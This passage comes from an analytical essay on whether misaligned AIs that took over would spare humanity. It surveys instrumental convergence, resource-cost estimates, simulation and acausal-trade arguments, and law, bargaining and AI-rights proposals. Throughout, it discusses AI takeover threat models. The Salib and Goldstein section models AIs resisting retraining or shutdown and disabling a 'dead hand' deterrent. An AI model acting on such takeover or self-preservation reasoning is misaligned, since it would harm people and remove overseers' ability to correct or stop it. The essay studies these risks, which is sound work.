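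Thorstad argues that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AIs would lack such scruples or override them.

He describes two faults that would be serious enough. An AI might give far too little weight to people's loss of power, with complete indifference as the extreme case. Or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss. The second fault corresponds to the theorem about limited concern, because the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

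Thorstad doubts that designers would build an AI with either fault. In the Bit Universe, a number fixed in advance sets how much the agent cares about each region, and Thorstad points out that designers could make the number for the human region large. The agent would then move resources towards people. Any agent responsible for several regions will sometimes take from one to benefit another, as governments do, and this need not be a disaster. He adds that designers could cap the agent's utility, make the agent averse to risk, or penalise acts that people would probably judge catastrophic.

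One reply is that developers reward behaviour during training and hope that the right goals result, rather than directly setting how much an AI cares about people. Thorstad himself reports that an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He answers that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people would object to. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, as in Russell's story, it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that the model recognised the objection, but much weaker evidence about what a system with the power to carry out the plan would do, since GPT-4o was only answering a question.

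Another reply is that assigning a large number to the human region would not be enough to protect people. The agent in the Bit Universe fills a region it cares about with 1s, whatever the inhabitants want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a real AI's preferences would similarly fail to match human ones, which are complicated and did not come from the AI. Thorstad correctly objects that the theorems do not support this claim. The model does not include people's wishes, so the claim needs evidence about how AI systems acquire their goals.

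### Goals chosen at random

Gallow instead treats a superintelligent agent's desires as random, because nobody knows what they are. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get wealth much more easily. He answers that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, which nobody knows.

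On these assumptions, Gallow finds no reason to give better than even odds to choices that gain resources. He does find biases towards preserving desires, leaving less to chance, and making choices that allow more choices later. These biases need not be strong, because he calls a choice favoured if the agent is more likely to make it than it would be by picking at random, as he explained to a commenter. With ten options, an 11 per cent chance would qualify. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of the conclusions he shares with Bostrom. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

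Another commenter complained that Gallow's examples included no actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove claims about every decision an agent could face, not about one scenario. But claims that general cannot draw on facts about this world, such as how many different projects need energy.

Random desires are also different from indifference. Gallow's agent gives a separate value to every complete way the world could be, so it nearly always has some preference about what happens to people. When it compares two worlds, it is as likely to prefer the one that is better for them as the one that is worse. The telescope builder has no such preference. Its goal is also more orderly, because it values a world with 1,001 telescopes slightly more than one with 1,000. Most goals in this debate, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, are orderly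 in the same way. For an AI with such a goal, Gallow's odds are a poor guide to whether it would gather resources.

### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or change their probability. He then considers an agent that has goals we know nothing about.

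If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If an option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney considers this some support for the idea that AIs would gather resources, although he admits that the claim that resources help with every goal is a considerable idealisation.

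Most real choices make some things possible and rule out others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent.

- An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out. It is then certain to be satisfied, whereas the other option gives it about a 92 per cent chance.
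- An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers to raise its chance to 25 per cent. Ruling out some other outcome would give it only 11 per cent.

Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict an agent's choices without more information about the agent's goals.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would appeal to agents with nearly any goal, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. An AI that was one of many agents with comparable power would be much harder to predict.

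Tarsney also argues that Gallow's odds should not reassure anyone, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He leaves open when one agent's power comes at the expense of others. If friends ordering a pizza are each willing to accept anyone's choice of toppings, they can all have complete power over the pizza without taking any from each other. Sharing power is harder when a village and an AI both need the same valley.

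### A conditional result

These critics do not refute the theorem about an indifferent agent, but it applies only to an AI that meets its conditions. The AI must give people no weight, or too little to outweigh what it would gain by taking what they need. Its goals must be open-ended enough for more resources to help, and it must be able to take those resources while giving up less than it gains. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares acknowledged that the argument from indifference does not by itself show that everyone would probably die. He wrote that one must also show that AIs are unlikely to care about people at all.

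The theorem also doesn't show how much the AI would gain. When the desert is available, the telescope builder fells the forest to gain 12 telescopes on top of 1,010. It would spare the valley and its people if it valued them as much as 13 telescopes, and Christiano expects that sparing humanity would take a far smaller share of a real AI's resources.

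## What it would cost an AI to spare people

Some people expect humanity to survive an AI takeover because an AI would gain very little by taking what people need, so even slight concern for their survival could make it hold back. This argument depends on how small the gain is and whether an AI would have any concern for people at all.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose an AI is building a Dyson sphere and has to decide whether to leave a gap so that light still reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and an area of πR². By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d, about 150 billion metres. That sphere has an area of 4πd², so Earth's share of the light is:

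πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The gap would cost the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky uses this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which argues against the claim that AIs will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

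Yudkowsky argues that a powerful mind won't give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He compares such a mind to Arnault, but he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time, at random, he would run out of money after a little over two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

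Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone, although growing food would take much more. He thinks people's survival would depend largely on whether the AI cared about them, and hardly at all on how abundant resources were.

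Some readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* thought Arnault was a poor choice of example. One estimated that he had given around $100 million to charity, over a million times more than $77, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Another pointed out that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a request for money. But Arnault has ordinary human sympathies, so neither objection shows that an AI without them would spare people. The objections do suggest that a very rich agent could do a lot of good with only a little sympathy.

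The comparison also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's short argument for this is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. So a modest AI wouldn't protect people from a more ambitious one built later.

### The price of a short delay

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano replied to Soares with an estimate of everything an AI would gain by killing people, not just the sunlight. He guessed that it could increase its resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth, mostly by saving time. Building factories and power plants as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI down by something like a month. He finds a ruined climate a much more plausible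 cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

A one-month delay would matter so little to the AI because it would be planning on such a long timescale. Suppose the matter and energy it could ever reach will move out of its reach at a steady rate over ten billion years. There are 120 billion months in that time, so a delay of one month would lose one part in 120 billion of those resources. A delay of a year would lose one part in ten billion.

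Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research on deaths from AI takeover give similar figures. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and the AIs to give up well under a billionth of what they would eventually have.

The AI would also have to keep the people it spared from building a rival. Soares thinks taking them apart would be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that running the guards would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses.

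Christiano points out that a trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, shared among all of humanity. People already spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's motives were even roughly as varied, he argues, it would probably spend a trillionth of its resources on the species that made it. He could see putting the chance that an AI would care this much as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

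These calculations hold only for a patient AI. Suppose an AI valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it waited. A one-month delay would then reduce the value of everything it hoped to achieve by about 0.4 per cent, a loss hundreds of millions of times larger than in the earlier example. An AI that cared only slightly about people would not accept that loss. Greenblatt accepts this, but points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people. A race between AIs could also make a short delay very damaging to an AI's goals.

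### Whether a little concern is easy to create

Soares replies that an AI would not pick up slight concern for people along the way. He writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such concern is almost as hard to create as full alignment, referring to what the AI would care about once it had become extremely capable and had thought its own goals through.

A weak AI might look after people because they are the nearest thing it can find to what it values. A stronger one might be able to make something that fits its values better. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to humans who want to protect nature but, given the power, might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. The result might be very different from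 the nature they set out to protect.

Christiano thinks this makes concern sound rarer and more delicate than it is. By kindness he means caring, at least slightly, about what weaker beings want. Humans are the only known highly intelligent species, and he estimates that they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on such kindness. Today's AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. He accepts that an AI might be less kind than people are, but sees no reason to be confident that it would be a million times less kind. He also thinks that people who want to help someone will usually try something else if they find that the person hates the help.

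Soares answered that people might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would never have chosen at the start. Teenagers, for example, might permanently commit themselves to their current philosophy if they had the power to. But the exchange made him a little more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

Humans are only one intelligent species, so their treatment of animals is weak evidence about AIs, and their record is not entirely comforting. People spend money on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. Human concern protects pandas much better than chickens, because people give up little by leaving pandas alone, while chickens are useful to them. If an AI's concern for people worked the same way, it might keep the AI from harming them as a side effect of its industry, but not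 from exploiting them if they were useful.

### Concern that people would hate

Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would come to value things just because its training data mentioned them, and suspect that picking up values this way is a human habit, perhaps connected with peer pressure. They add that an AI that did so would also need some bias towards the values people like, or it would care about Hell as much as about Heaven.

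Yudkowsky and Soares list ways things could still go badly even if an AI acquired a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and devoted a billionth of the universe to it.

- The AI grants every wish, within a small budget of energy, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It puts people in separate places so that they can't kill each other, and most of them ruin their own minds with careless wishes.
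- It governs forever by the values of the 2020s, even if people outgrow them.
- It counts nearly all living things as people, and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.
- It copies human brains into a computer and leaves them to themselves, and the first copies to master the system become permanent dictators.

They offer the list to show that there are many ways to care slightly about people, few of which lead to a future people would want, and they stress that its items are not predictions. An AI's other preferences could also interfere with its care for people. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to remove some things.

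This is a strong argument that people wouldn't live well under such an AI, but a weaker one that they wouldn't survive, because in most of these examples people, or at least copies of their minds, are still alive. Christiano's claim was mainly about survival, so he could accept most of the list and still think that an AI with slight concern probably wouldn't kill everyone.

### Where slight concern might come from

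Some people argue that an AI with even slight concern for humans would spare them, because doing so would take few of its resources. They have proposed three main sources of that concern. The first, training, is the least speculative because researchers can at least study how AI systems acquire their values. An AI might keep a little of the kindness its developers rewarded, even if its main goals turned out badly.

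A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a numerical example of what such a trace would have to look like. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every human it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. If it killed all eight billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, as many as it could gain by using 8 million stars. It would therefore give up the Solar System to keep people alive, but it would never give them any other star that it could use.

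The reader put the chance of this at about 1 per cent, arguing that developers who could give an AI such a precise form of concern would probably have been able to prevent the takeover too. The argument has some merit, but it depends on slight concern having to be deliberate. Christiano expects it to be one of many stray preferences left over from a messy process. Such a process could also leave an AI with a stray preference for doing something terrible to people, since they are so prominent in its training.

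The second possible source is trade with other civilisations. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who were willing to pay for humans. It could keep people alive to sell them, or store scans of their brains. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans, but it might then have no need for the people.

In a stranger version, known as acausal trade, the two sides never meet or communicate. Each predicts what the other would do and acts as if they had made a deal. Suppose that in some other branch of reality, people kept control of their AI and now run their own universe. They might devote a small part of it to the goals of AIs that took over elsewhere, as long as those AIs spared the humans there. An AI that could predict this might spare people to get that share. In a related proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence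 of what similar agents far away are choosing, so if it is generous, it can expect them to be generous too.

Christiano thinks arguments like these are quite strong when so little is at stake. Soares says evidential cooperation has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade is impossible. Heinen criticises Scott Alexander's account, in which advanced civilisations in separate universes simulate each other and come to share the same values. According to Heinen, the trade fails whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect.

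Even if such trades are possible, someone has to want to trade for human survival. Soares asks why anyone with enough resources would choose to save humans instead of, say, getting giant gold obelisks. Greenblatt replies that it would be enough for a tiny fraction of civilisations to spend a modest share of their resources on saving humans. His sceptical reader thinks these civilisations would need unusual tastes, because they would have to miss humanity in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The reader gave a probability of about 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent to all forms of trade with aliens.

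The third source is the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Bostrom also discussed it in *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture".

People who kept control of their AI could run simulations in which a young AI appears to have just defeated its makers. If the simulated AI spared its humans, they would reward it by putting some of their resources toward its goals. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth might not be able to tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their AIs, and each of those runs two simulations. There would then be two simulated victories for every real one, so an AI that seemed to have just won should think it two-thirds likely that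 it was in a simulation.

The AI wouldn't have to think a simulation nearly that likely. Suppose that sparing people means giving up a billionth of a universe, and that the AI expects a reward of a millionth of a universe for doing so if it is in a simulation. If it sees a 1 per cent chance of being in one, its expected reward is a hundred-millionth of a universe, ten times what it gives up.

This calculation depends on the AI knowing what the test is for. A games company might be running the simulation to find a convincing villain, in which case the AI would win by killing everyone. The AI might also notice differences between a simulation and the real world that its makers had missed. And the people who promise the reward would have to deliver it after they were already safe. Greenblatt lists both trade and simulations among the reasons an AI might spare people, but admits it isn't obvious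 that an AI would care about them. Everything these two arguments assume about the universe beyond Earth is guesswork, including whether anyone exists there to reward the AI.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt combined these considerations and guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, and about 50 per cent of people would die in expectation. The second figure is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, so an even chance of everybody dying or nobody dying would also give 50 per cent.

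Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least slight concern for people's survival, and 20 per cent likely that this concern would fail to save them. The AIs might be impatient, or caught in a race they couldn't agree to stop. They might also never get around to saving people. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work.

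This gives a chance of 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 per cent, that slight concern exists and is enough. The AIs might also care much more, with perhaps a 30 per cent chance that they would devote over a thousandth of their resources to people. He therefore lowers the chance that concern is not enough from 20 per cent to 15, which raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, so he settles on about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

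In expectation, industry kills about 30 per cent of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this. Outcomes in which most but not all people die add about 7, and outcomes with fewer deaths add about another 7.

He then considers AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Finally, if industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 per cent of people, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

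If we treat the three chances of extinction as independent, humanity avoids all of them with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. That leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction, close to the 25 per cent that Greenblatt gives. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that all these causes together would kill around 35 per cent of people. The total is:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

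The result depends heavily on his first number. His 15 per cent chance of extinction from industry equals his chance that the AIs have no concern, and he believes that AIs with total power and no concern would end up killing everyone. If we treat the two chances as the same, we can change the chance of slight concern and keep his other numbers as they are.

| Chance of slight concern | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
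|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt's guess) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% (about as low as Christiano would go) | 54% | 70% |
| 12.5% (the middle of the sceptical reader's range) | 89% | 93% |

The three rows differ only in how likely the AIs are to care slightly about people. Someone who agrees with Soares on that point could accept all the other numbers in Greenblatt's notes and still expect nearly everyone to die.

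### Higher estimates, and how firm any of them are

One critic of the notes, writing in 2026, put the expected share of people who would die after a takeover at around 89 per cent. The critic thinks an AI is unlikely to kill only about half of humanity, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would wipe them out to end the threat. The critic compares this to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers without killing the rest.

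The critic's own forecast covers futures with and without a takeover:

- There is a 29 per cent chance that humanity dies out, or that only a tiny fraction survives in something like a zoo.
- There is an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people.
- There is a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

We get 89 per cent if we count the first two groups as takeovers and assume that half of people die in the second, which makes expected deaths (29 + 4) / 37. But this excludes takeovers in which almost nobody dies, the outcome predicted by the argument that sparing people would take few resources. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, the figure would fall to 33 / 47, or about 70 per cent. The critic and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they count different futures as takeovers.

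There has never been an AI takeover to learn from, so each input to these numbers is one person's judgement, and multiplying judgements together doesn't make them more reliable. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent. When asked why it was so high, the commenter said it felt more like a third that day, and later lowered it to 20 per cent.

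Christiano also puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. This is close to Greenblatt's figure, although it measures something slightly different. Their agreement adds little evidence, because both men rely on many of the same arguments about slight concern. Greenblatt doubts that the exact number should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible whether the chance was 25 per cent or 90. But the difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether she could expect to be left in peace.

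### Alive in a shelter

Even the people who survive in these estimates might not be left alone. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, especially if they agreed to it.

Keeping people only as software would take the fewest resources, but it is also the form of survival furthest from ordinary life. Greenblatt guesses that it might take around a trillionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people's bodies alive would take more, and preserving Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. An AI willing to use enough resources to shelter people but not to preserve Earth would keep them alive while destroying the places where they had lived.

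A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a related problem. If an economy were taking Earth apart, somebody would have to make the air, food and safe living space that people now simply have. An AI might care enough about a person to pay a dollar for her survival, but still let her die because a place in a space habitat cost more.

Under Greenblatt's definitions, people count as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone very different, or turns them into software in a way they would reject on reflection. But someone who agreed to become software counts as alive, and so does someone who spends the rest of her life in a shelter. She may have agreed only because the alternative was to die with the oceans. In Bales's terms, the AI would dominate her completely, and she could do very little without its permission. The 50 per cent of people who survive in Greenblatt's estimate could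 include many people like her, and he gives no separate figure for those who would keep their homes, their work and access to the outside world.

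## Whether law and trade would protect people without power

Most trade is between people who care little about each other. A shopkeeper serves strangers because they pay, and neither side robs the other, partly because the police and courts might step in. Some people expect AIs to behave the same way. If they are right, humans could be safe as owners and trading partners even if AIs lacked the slight concern for them that Christiano and Greenblatt hope for. But this kind of protection would do little for people who own nothing and have nothing to sell.

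### One law for people and AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply, and feel safe from theft and violence. Few would choose by looking up how the inhabitants had answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way, and needn't care much about what robots want if robots mostly get it through voluntary exchange.

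Hanson expects people and robots to be able to work together until robots become vastly more capable. After that, he expects people to have few skills to offer and to live on what they own, like pensioners who have retired abroad. They will therefore need their neighbours to respect their property. He thinks this "retirement income" could buy people a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich civilisation.

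Hanson writes that people could prosper for a long time if AIs kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. He doesn't show in the post that they would. One reason they might is that making an exception for people could cause problems for the AIs themselves. AIs that trade with each other need to know who owns what, and if some of them seized all human property, the rest might wonder whose property would be next. People and AIs might also own shares in the same companies and owe each other money, so their finances would be hard to separate.

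But a legal system may be able to deny protection to one group without threatening everyone else's, if it is clear who belongs to that group. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts among free people for centuries while denying slaves nearly all legal protection. European settlers in America had elaborate property law, and took land from the people who already lived there. Neither the slave owners nor the settlers concluded that their own property was unsafe. The line between humans and machines would be at least as easy to draw. A reader of Hanson's post *Chalmers Reply #2* pointed out that property is a social and political convention.

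Hanson's argument also depends on a balance of power among the AIs. If many AIs have similar strength, they need a law to restrain one another, and that law might also protect people. A single AI with no rivals would not need such a law.

Even a law that AIs followed perfectly would do little for someone who owned almost nothing. A retired couple with a house and some shares in a power company might live well under it. A day labourer with no savings would have no retirement income, and the law that protected the couple's house would also stop the labourer from taking food from a full granary. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, which he thinks would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs will always have good values, but this would also require money.

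### Why an AI might prefer to bargain

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that an AI with different goals from ours would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. War uses up resources, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on how to divide them. Barnett says rational parties fight mainly when they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a deal, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AIs. He doesn't think peace is certain, and puts the chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at around 5 per cent if transformative AI arrives this century.

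*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) illustrates the same logic with numbers. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent on average, so both would prefer a deal that gave each of them more than that. The first row of the table shows this example, and the other rows show cases where the AI is stronger and the war less destructive.

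| Chance that the AI wins | Resources destroyed | Least the AI would accept | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

People can therefore bargain for only as much as the AI would lose in a war. A share of 0.2 per cent might be plenty in an economy that spanned the Solar System, but it would be a disaster on today's Earth, where farming alone uses about a third of the land.

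The AI might also grow stronger after making the deal. If it agreed to leave people 28 per cent while it was weaker, it would have a reason to break the agreement once it could win nearly everything at little risk. People would need a lasting way to punish it. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, which, if the AI took over, would automatically destroy resources it wanted. The system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it.

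A person with no weapons and no control over a data centre has nothing to offer in these negotiations and has to rely on a government or company to bargain for her. Governments sometimes protect their citizens in peace treaties, but they also hand over whole provinces without asking the inhabitants.

### Rights that would make peace pay

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make such a conflict less likely. They propose giving capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights without being people. The proposal's purpose is to keep humans safe, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

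At present, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company gains by retraining it or switching it off, and the AI may gain by resisting. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to ignore the other side or to attack it, meaning they try to disempower it permanently. The payoffs are illustrative, and each cell gives the AIs' payoff first.

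| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too, instead of nothing. The same is true for humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

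A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because the winner of the war could ignore the courts. Small contracts might, because a court could still order a side that cheated to pay. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. If every exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, each side has 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be switched off would be much less reliable, since it would benefit AIs but leave people worse off, and people would be tempted to take it back.

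Their calculation leaves out impatience. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed to make trade better than a surprise attack, but this holds only if the AI is patient enough. If each exchange is worth 0.06 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.0006, or 5,000, so trade never becomes better than an attack. With one exchange a day, such an AI would value rewards about 20 per cent less for each year it had to wait.

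Even two patient sides might fight, because each does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but does better by attacking if it expects an attack. They would have to convince each other that they meant to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights would help to signal that intent.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this research concerns groups of humans with similar abilities, so it provides little evidence about trade with a partner that could eventually do everything better than humans.

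In *44*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2025), Salib discusses a more unequal case. He points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources with no serious military obstacle, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. This is a better comparison, but Guatemalans still grow the coffee. If machines could grow it more cheaply, trade would give the United States less reason to leave Guatemala alone.

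The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which people can't easily control but which would still risk a great deal in a war. Salib and Goldstein say that giving rights to an AI so strong that it had nothing to fear or gain from people would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Because trade might help a moderately powerful AI become that strong, they would attach duties to its rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight, and would not give it a right to copy itself.

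The model treats all humans as one player, but peace between AIs and the owners of computers doesn't by itself give everyone else a share of the gains. A company might sell an AI computing time and keep everything it received in return. Other people might still benefit, because a cheap vaccine can do more for a poor family than for a rich one, but the company could charge more than the poor family could pay.

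### How a person could trade with an AI that is better at everything

Somebody who owns no computers could still sell her work, and an AI might buy it even if the AI could do the same work better. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, the gains from trade depend on how much each side has to give up to make something.

Suppose an AI has 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day and can use each one to make a chair or translate 10 pages. A person works 10 hours a day and can make one chair or translate one page in an hour. The AI is much faster at both, but it gives up 10 pages of translation for each chair it makes, while she gives up only one.

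The AI and the person both want five chairs a day and as many translated pages as possible. If they don't trade, the AI spends 5 kilowatt-hours on chairs and the other 15 on translation, while the person spends half her day on each. If they do trade, she makes 10 chairs and sells five to the AI for five translated pages per chair.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 chairs, 150 pages | 5 chairs, 175 pages |
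| Person | 5 chairs, 5 pages | 5 chairs, 25 pages |

After trading, the AI and the woman both have the chairs they wanted and more pages than before. Any price between one and ten pages per chair would leave both better off. The AI can gain from the trade without liking or needing her, as long as it has something better to do than make chairs.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers more efficiently than people could, but steering repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes, so it might pay people to do the repairs. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a use for that computing power, and as it got better at finding primes, it would give up more of them by doing repairs itself.

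This answers the claim that a cleverer being has no use for a less clever one. It also gives some hope to people who own nothing, because anyone who can work can sell their labor. But the example leaves out what the person needs to stay alive.

### When a wage is too low to live on

Suppose the chair maker has no other income and sells all 10 chairs she makes each day for energy, which she uses for food, heating and everything else she needs. The AI can make a chair with one kilowatt-hour, so it won't give her more than that for one of hers. She can therefore earn at most 10 kilowatt-hours a day, which is enough if she needs 8 to live.

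Now suppose the AI builds a better robot, which can make a chair with half a kilowatt-hour. She still has a comparative advantage in making chairs, since the AI gives up five pages for each chair it makes and she gives up only one page. The AI would buy her chairs for 0.4 kilowatt-hours each, and both of them would gain from the trade. But she would still starve, because the most she can earn is 5 kilowatt-hours a day and she can't live on that.

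If she owned a solar panel that gave her 8 kilowatt-hours a day, she could live without selling anything. She would gain the same amount from trade as a neighbour with no panel, but only the neighbour would need those gains to survive.

AI demand for energy can also hurt people who never work for an AI. Suppose people use translated pages as money, and a barber earns 100 pages a day from his neighbours. An AI can translate 10 pages with a kilowatt-hour of energy, so a kilowatt-hour costs 10 pages, and the 8 kilowatt-hours the barber needs each day cost 80. If the AI learns to translate twice as many pages with the same energy, it will pay up to 20 pages per kilowatt-hour, and the barber's daily needs will cost 160 pages. He is as good a barber as before, but he can no longer afford to live unless his neighbours can pay more for haircuts.

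Hanson discusses a milder version of this in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. If other people's descendants become richer than yours, they may outbid yours for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. He points out that this matters less if the richer descendants prefer mountains. AIs would compete with people for energy and land even if they had no interest in sea views. Hanson himself notes that most horses could not earn their upkeep once machines replaced them.

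Yudkowsky also uses the example of horses in his essay about sunlight. He works through a case in which two countries both gain by trading hot dogs and buns, then explains that the arithmetic assumes both countries' workers will go on existing. It doesn't show that hiring workers is more profitable than taking the resources that keep them alive. Europeans could trade with Native Americans, but the Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

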